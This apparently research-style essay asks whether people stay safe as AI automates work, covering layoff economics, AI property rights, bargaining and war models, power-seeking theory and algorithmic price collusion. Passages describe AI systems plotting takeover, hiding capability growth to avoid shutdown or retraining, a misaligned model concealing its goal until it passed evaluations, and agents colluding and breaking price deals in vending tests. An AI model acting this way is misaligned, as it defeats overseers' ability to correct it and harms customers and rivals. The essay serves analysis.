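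Machines may also remain imperfect substitutes for people for a long time, and while they do, more AI can raise wages. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution to the fact that labour was the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* suggests the effects could be mild at first. Even in its extreme scenario, where AI makes the economy 32% larger by 2030, wages in cognitive jobs are only 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other jobs grow faster.

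Good wages during this period would not show that the danger had passed. In a talk, also titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek said that automation would probably raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. He added that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Technology created jobs in the past because people were the scarce input.

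Some optimists accept that wages will collapse. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect full automation to make most people much better off, because people also earn money from investments. This may well be true of anyone with a pension fund or a government that taxes AI profits. But it differs from the argument that people will still be needed, because it depends on people keeping their property and political rights after employers stop needing them.

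### Ten firms and their customers

If workers lose their bargaining power, they might still have some as customers, because a company that sells to the public has a reason not to impoverish it.

But companies share their customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a group of identical firms whose workers buy what the firms sell. In the model, every firm can see exactly how layoffs reduce spending.

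Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI can do the job for 30, so replacing the worker saves 70. The worker recovers only a fifth of the lost income and spends 80 less on the products of ten firms, including the former employer. The ten firms share sales equally, so the firm that made the cut loses 8 in sales and the other nine lose 72 between them. The table shows what a firm gains or loses when each firm has one such job to cut.

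| | Nine rivals keep their workers | Nine rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | 0 | −72 |
| This firm automates | +62 | −10 |

The firm is 62 better off if it automates, whatever its rivals do. So all ten automate, and each loses 10, a loss they would have avoided if they had all kept their workers. A promise not to automate would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

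The full model is less stark, because some jobs are harder to automate than others. If each firm starts with the easiest jobs, and the extra cost of automating a job rises steadily from 0 to *k* for the hardest, each firm automates a share of its jobs equal to

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

where *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* is the spending lost per job and *N* is the number of firms. The share that would maximise their combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative values equivalent to a saving of 70 and lost spending of 35. With ten firms and a *k* of 100, each automates 66.5% of its jobs, when 35% would be best for all of them.

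### Why lower wages and new firms do not help

Layoffs should push wages down, which makes people cheaper to employ and automation less attractive. In the ten-firm example, suppose the wage falls from 100 to 60. Automating a job now saves 30 and costs the ten firms 48 in sales, but the firm that automates loses only 4.8 of that, so it still gains 25.2. Firms stop replacing people only when the wage falls below about 33, barely more than the cost of the AI, and at that wage even the workers who still have jobs can't buy much.

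Free entry does not fix the problem, because it changes the number of firms without making any of them bear the whole loss. If losses drove half the firms out of business, each of the remaining five would bear 16 of the lost 80 and still gain 54 by automating. If high profits drew in ten more firms, each firm would bear only 4. More competition therefore makes restraint less likely, although it usually discourages firms from harming customers.

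If firms paid a tax of 72 on each job they automated, equal to the harm that automating the job does to their rivals, none of the ten would automate. A basic income would not have that effect, because it would add the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm laid anyone off. But lawmakers would have to pass the tax over the objections of firms that would each gain by avoiding it.

Restraint can also sustain itself in some markets. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where firms choose between a team of specialists who use AI and AI that mostly works alone. A team costs the same whether business is good or bad, but its work is better, so the firm keeps more of each sale after paying its outside AI supplier.

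Suppose a firm keeps 80% of its sales if it has a team, which costs 20, and 60% if it doesn't. Local people own all the firms and spend five sixths of their income locally. Outside clients spend 40 at each firm.

| Per firm | All keep teams | All automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 80 |
| Fees to the AI supplier | 24 | 32 |
| Payroll | 20 | 0 |
| Profit | 76 | 48 |
| Profit of a firm that switches alone | 72 | 44 |

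Both outcomes are stable, because a firm that switches alone earns less in either case. A region that starts with teams can keep them without a permanent tax, and one that has already lost them can bring them back with a temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep teams. This is the most convincing version of the customer argument, but it requires human teams to keep producing better work than AI alone.

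### When companies can do without customers

In the ten-firm example, joint automation hurts the firms partly because AI still costs 30 per job. If that cost fell to 10, automating a job would save 90 and reduce the firms' combined sales by only 80, so all ten firms would gain from automating together. A monopolist would automate too, even though it bears the whole loss of sales. The model's mechanism for over-automation therefore needs competition, but mass layoffs are profitable even without competition if AI is cheap enough.

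The example also leaves out how owners spend their savings. In the basic model, they spend none of their profits on the firms' products. In the illustration, where each automated job saves 70 and loses 35 in sales, the incentive to over-automate disappears if owners spend at least half of their profits on those products.

The economist Tyler Cowen extends this argument in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He argues that if AI produces a huge quantity of goods and its owners earn billions, somebody must be buying those goods. Prices fall until the goods sell. Cowen adds that this holds whether or not income is distributed fairly.

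Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, looks for conditions under which demand would collapse. On an imaginary island, ten owners each want 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines replace all 100 workers and could produce 10,000 units, but the owners buy only 200 and nobody buys the rest. In a more realistic example, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and output falls by almost half because owners spend only a fifth of each extra dollar.

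Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely because rich people keep finding new things to want, savings can pay for new investment, and governments would probably set up something like a public fund that gives everyone a share of the profits. Imas also warns that people can suffer badly even while the economy keeps growing.

These replies are reassuring about total output, but they weaken the customer argument. If owners' spending and investment can keep factories busy, companies do not need to sell to people who have lost their jobs.

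### Machines as buyers

Companies may not need workers' savings either. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for its own expansion, a point they call breakaway. Suppose that continuing to automate costs 33 a year and that the owners of machines and AI save half their income. If they earn 60 out of a total income of 100, they save 30, and the remaining 3 has to come from workers' savings. If their income rises to 70, they save 35 and can cover the whole cost themselves.

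Owners can profit from automation even if the economy shrinks, for example if total income falls to 96 while their part of it rises to 70. Edhan and Hellman prove that a large enough shift of income towards owners can make up for lower output. A limit on total output would therefore not necessarily stop owners from automating.

Machines can replace people's spending as well as their work and savings. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines alike as entities that supply work and use up resources. People use food, machines use electricity, and the economy's output can go to either, so an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. In the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek points to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018 as an early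 sign. The four largest technology companies expected to spend over thirty times as much on data centres in 2026. People still decide on this spending, and mostly hope to earn it back from other people, but it shows how large a market can grow without selling anything that households use.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that if people command a shrinking share of resources, markets may stop making the goods they need and serve more profitable AI activities instead. Entertainment might be nearly free while land and energy became too expensive for most people. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should serve people by following what they buy, but that rule gives no weight to people with nothing to spend.

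*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises an objection to the idea that AI will spend money for its own purposes. The human owner of a company run by AI will not want the company's assets spent on the AI's private aims. People will also keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

The objection is strong against an AI that openly spends its owner's money on itself. It is weaker when the AI's purchases make the owner richer, because an owner whose AI earns more by buying chips than by making bread has no reason to intervene. The objection also depends on owners noticing what their AI is buying. Votes could protect people who have no wages and own nothing, but a government that no longer depended on their taxes or work would have less reason to listen to them.

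## The argument that trade pays better than conflict

People whom nobody needs as workers, customers or taxpayers may still be safe if others gain more by trading with them than by robbing them. War destroys property and kills trading partners, and the side that starts it may lose. Even an AI that cares nothing for people might therefore do better by buying what it wants from them than by taking it. The same reasoning applies to rival states.

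The argument depends on three conditions. Fighting must waste enough that some peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. The two sides must be able to find such a deal and trust each other to keep it. The stronger side must also have no less wasteful way than war to get better terms. People who make the argument mostly defend the first two conditions and say less about the third.

### Getting rich within the law

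Matthew Barnett, a co-author of *Life after work*, argues that an AI that wants power can get it by working, saving and investing, as ambitious people do. If it is far more skilled than people, it will earn far higher wages, so it does not need a coup. A takeover might fail and leave the AI with nothing. Even planning one is dangerous, because it requires allies, any of whom might reveal the plan. Barnett adds that AIs will become obsolete too, as newer models overtake them. An AI that helps to rob the obsolete sets a precedent that its successors could use against it.

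Suppose an AI could lawfully come to own 10% of the world's wealth, and that a takeover attempt would have a 5% chance of winning it everything and a 95% chance of getting it destroyed. The attempt is worth 5% of the world's wealth on average, so the AI does better by obeying the law. But an AI that isn't allowed to own anything gets nothing by obeying the law, so even a 5% chance is attractive. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, including the right to own themselves and to make contracts, which would give them less reason to deceive people. Barnett admits that the idea looks risky and would be unpopular.

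Critics reply that whatever the law allows, an AI that wants to break it has a reason to hide its plans. A thief lies about theft even if the law lets him own a house. The calculation also changes as AI gets stronger, and once the takeover has a 15% chance of success, the same AI expects to gain by attempting it.

### The game under present law

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It uses game theory to compare how humans and AIs would treat each other under different laws, with each group treated as a single player. In the model, the AIs have somewhat different goals from their owners and are strong enough that either side could win a war.

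An AI is currently its developer's property. If it pursues the wrong goals, the developer will switch it off or retrain it, and the courts and police will back the developer. A capable AI can foresee this. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
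|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The humans and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not deter them, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

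Laws against deleting AIs might help a little. In one version of the game, such a law lets humans put the AIs to work without destroying them, with payoffs of 1,500 for AIs that obey and 3,500 for the humans who exploit them. The AIs then obey, because rebelling would bring them only 1,000. But this result depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AIs from rebelling, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could have had by leaving the AIs alone. No such law could then produce the same result. Humans would also be tempted to repeal a protection that cost them money, and the AIs would expect them to do so.

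### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce an agreement of that size. It could not enforce a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke the contract and won. The AIs would also need the right to own property, or anyone could confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged them.

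In the model, each side earns 3 from every exchange, and they can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than a surprise attack would have brought. Unlike a ban on deletion, trade also makes humans richer, so they have a reason to keep the law that allows it.

This sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if the discount is high enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each side values the next exchange 1% less than the present one, even an endless series is worth only 300. For the series to be worth 5,000, the discount has to be less than 0.06% per exchange. If the two sides trade daily, the limit is about 20% a year, which is easy to meet. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone is patient enough. Trade must also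 have no known end. If both sides knew the date on which people would have nothing left to sell, the AIs would gain by attacking just before it, so the humans would gain by attacking slightly earlier.

Even in the best case, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so a side that expects an attack will attack too. Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should trade only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will. That threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 2% if it is worth 50,000.

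Some evidence from human conflicts supports the model. There is less violence between Hindus and Muslims today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But these cases mostly involve groups that could still do each other serious damage, and even then trade has not always prevented war, as in 1914, when countries went to war with some of their largest trading partners.

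Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails against an AI that could win a conflict with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human work. It also fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy to live and the AI would rather have it for itself. To keep AIs from becoming that powerful, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to report how it used its compute, for example, and could not improve itself without human oversight.

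### Why nobody robs Alaska

Unlike the previous version of the argument, Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* offers one that doesn't depend on people having something to sell. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and would easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that owners across the country would fear that their property would be taken next, so they would stop investing and there would soon be little worth owning. When the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops without payment after 1918, production collapsed, and within a few years Lenin allowed some private property again.

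If AIs hold property under the same laws as people, an AI that robs people weakens its own claim to what it owns, so people would be safe even if they did no work and lived on rents. Assadi sees a second benefit in giving AIs a right to their wages. Because AIs could then refuse to repay what their training cost, companies would have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to repay it.

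Assadi discusses three situations in which this protection would fail. In the first, one superintelligent AI is so far ahead that nobody else's confidence in property matters to it. Assadi put the chance of an explosion in AI software, which might produce such a system, at 5–10%. METR's later findings about faster progress at Anthropic make such a low estimate harder to rely on, though they do not show that an explosion is under way.

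In the second, AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi answers that a big difference in skill rarely leads to robbery when both parties live under the same law. For example, Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, but it does not take the cart of a man selling ice cream alone on a beach.

The third possibility is a rule that only AIs may own property. It is the hardest to dismiss, because seizing one group's property frightens only the owners who might be treated the same way. The United States forced the Cherokees off their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was a mistake, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars with them grew worse. But white landowners kept investing, because they could see that the government was choosing whose land to take by race and that their own farms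 were safe.

Assadi thinks a division between humans and AIs is less likely if many kinds of AI enter the economy gradually and work in the same organisations as people. Denying rights to all AIs would itself create that division. Gradual integration is a good reason to expect a slow transition to be safer, but it offers little protection in a fast one.

### A ruler with a stake in output

People might survive even under an AI that no law could restrain. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A bandit passing through takes everything he can carry, but one who settles down and rules the area takes less, because he wants people to produce for him next year too.

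Suppose people would produce 100 a year untaxed, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 90% reduces output to 10 and raises 9. A tax of 50% raises 25, the most any rate can raise. If the ruler also owns a quarter of whatever people have left after tax, its best rate falls to about 33%. If it owns half, its best rate is zero.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this to an AI too strong for anyone to punish or escape. Suppose looting would bring it 100 this year but only 20 in each later year, because people would see no point in producing more. Taxing would bring it 60 every year. The AI does better by taxing if it values next year's income more than half as much as this year's. Thompson expects it to be that patient, since software has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has more reason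 to loot, like the bandit who is passing through.

The AI in this model never trades with people, because taxing them always brings it more. Thompson acknowledges that the same logic applies to a slave owner who feeds and educates slaves to make them more productive. The argument also depends on the ruler having a stake specifically in what people produce. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce more, a ruler with a stake in total output would have a reason to replace the people.

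### Fearon's bargaining model

A weaker side that can still do some damage can hope for better terms than subjugation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when war is so wasteful. Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 100, each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and the war would destroy 20 of it. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, half of the remaining 80, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40.

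A deal of this kind exists under very broad conditions. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the first side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy value worth *a* to the first side and *b* to the second. The first side will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and the second will concede any share below *p* + *b*. These ranges overlap as long as war destroys some value for either side.

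The weaker side can still get a bad deal in this model. If an AI would win a war 95% of the time and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, the AI will insist on at least 0.85. People would get between nothing and 0.15, and they would still prefer that to war.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal. One is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, but both believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each then demands at least 60, and no division can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had contempt for the Japanese army, perhaps partly because it had hidden its abilities. Japan could hardly have corrected this view without helping Russia prepare.

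The other reason is that one side may be unable to bind itself to keep the deal.

The model also treats each side as a single actor that bears all of that side's losses in a war. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders collect the gains while their people suffer the losses, though he considers them very important in practice. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI company in a similar position. The company benefits from shutting down a disobedient system, but everyone is at risk if the system fights back.

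### A promise the AI cannot make

Suppose humans and an AI have an income of 1 a year to divide for five years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the damage costs each side 0.1 a year. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 a year to each, or 2.0 over the five years. Sharing the income equally would give each 2.5.

Next year the AI will be stronger, and humans' chance of winning will fall to 0.1. The AI could then expect 0.8 a year from a war (its 0.9 chance of winning minus the cost of 0.1). It will refuse any deal that gives it less, so humans cannot hold it to one that gives them more than 0.2 a year. Even if the AI hands over the entire income this year, humans will end up with 1.8 in total (1 this year and 0.2 in each of the next four), which is less than they can expect from fighting now.

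Both sides would have preferred to share equally, and the AI may sincerely offer to. But from next year on, the AI would gain by breaking its word, and nobody could stop it. Salib and Goldstein's model counts switching an AI off or retraining it as an attack, so fighting now need not mean a war. A developer may be able to do either with little effort while the AI is still weak. An AI that understands this has a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

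The result depends heavily on how far power shifts. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.2, they could hold the AI to 0.3 a year, and peace could bring them 2.2. A longer future makes the problem worse. Over ten years, fighting is worth 4.0 to humans and the best peaceful path only 2.8. A long future favours peace in Salib and Goldstein's game because both sides share in its gains, but it favours war here because the AI will be able to claim most of those gains.

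Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal avoids this trap because trade creates new wealth. The example partly supports this claim. If peaceful trade added 0.04 a year to the income, and humans received all of it, peace would be worth as much to them as fighting. But that assumes the AI always settles for the least it would accept. If the two sides instead split the gains from peace equally from next year, after each received what it could get by fighting, trade would have to add 0.2 a year. So trade can solve the commitment problem, but only if it is valuable enough and the weaker side keeps enough of the gain.

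*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states. A country that expects a rival to develop superintelligence first may believe this is its last chance to stop the rival, and the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its new power.

### Why both failures are likely between AI and humans

Goldstein is less hopeful about peace in another paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which argues that both of Fearon's failures are especially likely between AIs and humans. Each side would find it hard to judge who would win. Researchers struggle to measure what AI systems can do, and cannot read an AI's plans from its inner workings. The weapons would be new, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same facts.

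Power would also shift faster than it does between countries. A state may take decades to build a larger army, but an AI's abilities can jump when its developer adds data and compute, or when the AI begins to improve itself.

The third problem Goldstein raises is that the two sides lack obvious limits to set on a war. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities or stop at a river, because each side has cities and territory of its own. An AI may have no civilians, cities or land, and so nothing similar to offer in return. Even if both sides wanted to keep a war small, they might not find a limit that each expected the other to respect.

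Developers can run copies of a model through thousands of tests, which no country can do with an enemy general. Goldstein's comparison with states leaves out this human advantage. But the tests are reliable only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned decided to hide its goal until it had passed its evaluations.

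When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, a reader objected that neither humans nor AIs are likely to act as one party. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or a group acting together, powerful enough to compete with human states.

Goldstein's remedies follow from this diagnosis. Governments could invest in measuring AI capabilities and cap their growth, which would slow the shift in power. They could also give AIs a place in democratic institutions, or physical territory so that both sides had something similar to protect. A cap addresses the commitment example most directly, since humans would have no reason to fight this year if they expected to be nearly as strong next year. But the cap would have to bind every developer whose AI could upset the balance of power.

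### Making refusal worse

Avoiding war does not guarantee fair trade. A strategic actor can still trade, but first make refusal more painful for the other side. A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses a deal. Suppose two sides have 100 to share if they agree, and would get 40 and 20 if they did not. Agreement gives them an extra 40 in total. If they split that equally, the first side gets 60 and the second gets 40.

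Now suppose the first side ruins the second's alternative, so the second would get 0 without a deal. Agreement then yields 60 more than the two sides would get separately, and splitting that equally gives the first side 70 and the second 30. The first side profits from the sabotage if it costs less than 10.

Both sides still gain from trading. Compared with refusing to trade, the second side now gains 30, up from 20. Nobody has started a war, and the total is still 100. Someone who checked only that trade continued and that both sides had agreed to it would find nothing wrong.

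The employer in the previous section's example did this by buying a woman's plot of land to lower her wage. In Portugal, inquisitors singled out the richest Jewish merchants because they could extort money from them by threatening an inquisition. Salib and Goldstein mention that case to explain why AIs would need the right to sue. If people could destroy an AI whenever they liked, their offers to it would be closer to threats than to bargains. Humans have this kind of power over AIs under present law, since an owner can threaten to delete a system that refuses to work.

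People could also use the tactic to protect themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. The loss would hurt AIs much more than people, so AIs would have a worse alternative to peace and people could get better peace terms.

How much an actor gains this way depends on how the two sides bargain. In some economic models, a side's threat to walk away affects the split only if walking away would be better for it than the deal. Two equally patient sides would then share the 100 equally in both versions of the example, because neither 40 nor 20 is better than 50. The split in those models depends on how well each side can cope while the talks continue, so a strategic actor would instead try to make the delay harder for the other side, for example by cutting off its electricity until it signed.

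### When the weaker side can resist

Repeated dealing discourages sabotage if the victim can punish it. In the example, the first side gains 20 a year more from trading than from going alone. If the second side would stop trading for good after any sabotage, the first side would gain 10 once by sabotaging and then lose 20 every year.

But once its alternative is gone, the second side gets 30 by trading and nothing by refusing. It will probably give in, and the first side knows that. Repeated dealing therefore works much better when the injured side can recover. A farmer whose neighbour burns one harvest can refuse to deal with him after the next harvest, but if he has lost the land, he has nothing to live on while he refuses.

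Other trading partners may be able to punish the first side when the victim can't. If just one similar partner leaves because of what it saw, the first side loses 20 a year, twice what it gained. Fearon notes that reputation can change the outcome when similar situations are likely enough to come up again. An AI that expected to deal with people only once more, or to need none of them afterwards, would have no such reason to protect its reputation.

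A weaker party that expects to be robbed can also refuse to produce more than it needs to live on. Thompson borrows this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. A stronger party that wants more goods cannot steal them, because they have not been made yet, so it has to pay for them in advance. This gives people some power even against an AI they cannot punish, as long as it wants what they make and cannot force them to make it.

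Law can take away the profit if the damages are large enough to deter a party that expects to escape them some of the time, like triple damages in antitrust cases. Courts deal with arson and threats much better than with an employer who buys up land at the market price, because such purchases are usually legal. Courts also need someone to enforce their judgments against the stronger side, and an AI or a state may be too powerful for anyone to do so.

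Allies can restore the second side's outside option. If they promise the second side 20 whenever it refuses a deal, the split returns to 60 and 40. As long as the first side believes the promise, the two sides reach an agreement and the allies never have to pay. Japan's support for an Australian rare-earth producer similarly gave Japanese manufacturers another supplier if China cut them off.

The stronger side can try to change the alliance itself. It gains 10 if the allies' promise fails, so it would pay them up to 10 a year to withdraw that promise. Allies who would lose more than that by withdrawing it, perhaps because they would be the next victims, have good reason to refuse.

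## The argument that rival AI agents hold one another in check

Allies who expect to be the next victims have a reason to defend a weaker party even if nobody pays them. Some people think the same fear would keep order among AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. If many agents are about equally strong, any agent that tries to dominate threatens all the others, and together they can stop it.

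The engineer Eric Drexler defended a version of this idea in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*. He thought people could safely have very capable systems check one another's work. This would require many different systems, some assigned to criticise the rest, and limits on what the systems could tell one another.

The argument needs four conditions:

- The agents have comparable power.
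- Their interests conflict, so that one agent's dominance would be a loss to the others.
- They notice an attempt to dominate early enough to stop it.
- No group of them can gain more by colluding than by competing.

The first condition fails if one developer's lead helps it extend that lead, as in Sytsma's flywheel. The second is doubtful if most agents are copies of one model.

Even agents that resist one another may not protect anyone else. Suppose five agents each hold 18 of the world's 100 units of compute, people hold the other 10, and any group with more than half can take everything from the rest. One agent couldn't do this alone, because everyone else holds 82 units. But three agents together have 54, so they could rob the other two and the people. Their alliance would be shaky, because the two losing agents could offer one of the three a bigger share to change sides. People gain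 nothing from this instability, because three agents can win without their help and two can't win even with it.

If people held 20 units and each agent held 16, three agents would have only 48 and would need a fourth agent or the people to win. Two agents allied with the people would have 52. A balance among agents therefore protects people much better if people keep enough power to decide who wins.

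Agents can also constrain one another and still produce a bad result. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three rival booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables. The paper also describes a real check on a lone exploiter. The harder an agent exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the faster those people change it.

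### Why agents might keep their options open

An agent does not have to value power for its own sake to seek it. Money and computing time are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all try to get them. Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this intuition into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their measure, which they write as POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

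POWER(*s*) = the average, over goals, of ((1 − γ)/γ) × (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for spending one step in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from *s* onward if the agent makes the best choices. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and rescales the rest to an average per step.

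A robot has four possible states: On, Off, Kitchen and Garden. From On, it can move to any of the other three, where it then stays permanently. A goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward for Off averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. From On, the robot can choose the best of three states, and the highest of three random rewards averages 3/4, so the POWER of On is 3/4. With *k* states to choose from, the average is *k*/(*k* + 1).

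Being switched off is the best of the three outcomes for only a third of goals. For the other two thirds, the robot does better by avoiding the switch, even though none of those goals includes survival. With 99 rooms to choose from instead of two, it would do better by avoiding the switch for 99% of goals. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries, where one choice leads to counterparts of all the outcomes another choice offers, plus others.

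### What the theory leaves open

A state with more POWER is not always worth visiting. Suppose a long corridor leads to rooms A, B and C, and a short one leads only to B and C. The long corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and the short one 2/3. But if the extra walk slightly reduces the agent's reward, the agent should take the long corridor only when A is its favourite room, which is true for about a third of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* contains an example with the same numbers, and Turner repeated it in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

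A more serious objection is that developers do not draw goals at random. They train a system towards particular behaviour, and a robot trained to accept being switched off may accept it. The theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly, which no trained system does. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that reward during training strengthens certain habits of thought and action, and that the finished system need not be trying to get reward.

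Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that many imperfect decision-makers have tendencies similar to those of perfect ones, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. The objection about goals remains. The theory gives a reason to look for option-seeking in trained systems, but only tests can establish how common it is.

The examples also contain just one agent, so they cannot show what happens when two agents want the same thing.

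### When one agent's options are another's losses

An agent can keep its own options open without closing another's. Suppose two agents have five chips each, and an agent with *n* chips can carry out any one of *n* projects, so its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). If a factory makes three more chips for one agent, that agent's POWER rises from 0.83 to 0.89 and its rival's stays at 0.83.

If only ten chips exist, the three must come from the rival, whose POWER falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The first agent has harmed its rival without any interest in harming it. When agents need the same thing and its supply is fixed, an agent that keeps more options for itself leaves fewer for others.

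Going from nine chips to ten would leave the rival with no projects but raise the first agent's POWER by less than 0.01. An agent that wanted only to keep its options open would therefore have little reason to acquire the last chip. The incentive would be stronger for an agent that gains from its rival's weakness, like the trader who profits by ruining the other side's outside option. Sellers in the same market are in that position, because a seller can charge more when its competitor runs out of stock.

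### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Most experiments on collusion between machines concern prices. In the best known, a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two simple learning programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each program saw the previous round's prices, chose one of fifteen prices, and learned from its profit. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

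Each product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a cartel about 1.92. The programs earned the competitive profit plus roughly 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The threat of such a price war made undercutting unprofitable. The share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so more competitors helped customers but did not eliminate the problem.

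A regulator looking for secret messages would have found none, which makes the condition about detection harder to meet. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market, which would take centuries at one price a day.

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pricing agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents could read past prices, past profits and their own notes, but could not talk to each other. They soon charged more than competing sellers would have.

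The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. Agents charged more when their prompt stressed long-run profit than when it also pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. The agents' notes suggested that fear of a price war helped keep prices up.

High profits may not even require that kind of restraint. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent learns only from the strategies it has tried. Eventually it predicts their results almost perfectly and stops experimenting, although better strategies may remain untried. The firms can all earn high profits in separate niches, and their managers then have little reason to change anything. These agents have little conflict of interest, so they have no particular reason to watch one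 another.

### The vending machine tests

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. At that time, every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

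Newer models can run the business for a full simulated year. In the current version, an agent starts with $500 and must make as much money as it can. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, where customers almost always choose the cheapest product. The agents can email one another, and in a test in summer 2026 they did so under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

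That test set Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each was told to make more money than the others. They could report problems to a management address, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that every email got the same automatic reply, saying that management might or might not act, and that management never did.

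### What the agents did to their rivals

The agents fixed prices and then often cheated. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two agents to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for no less than $2.15. As soon as they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

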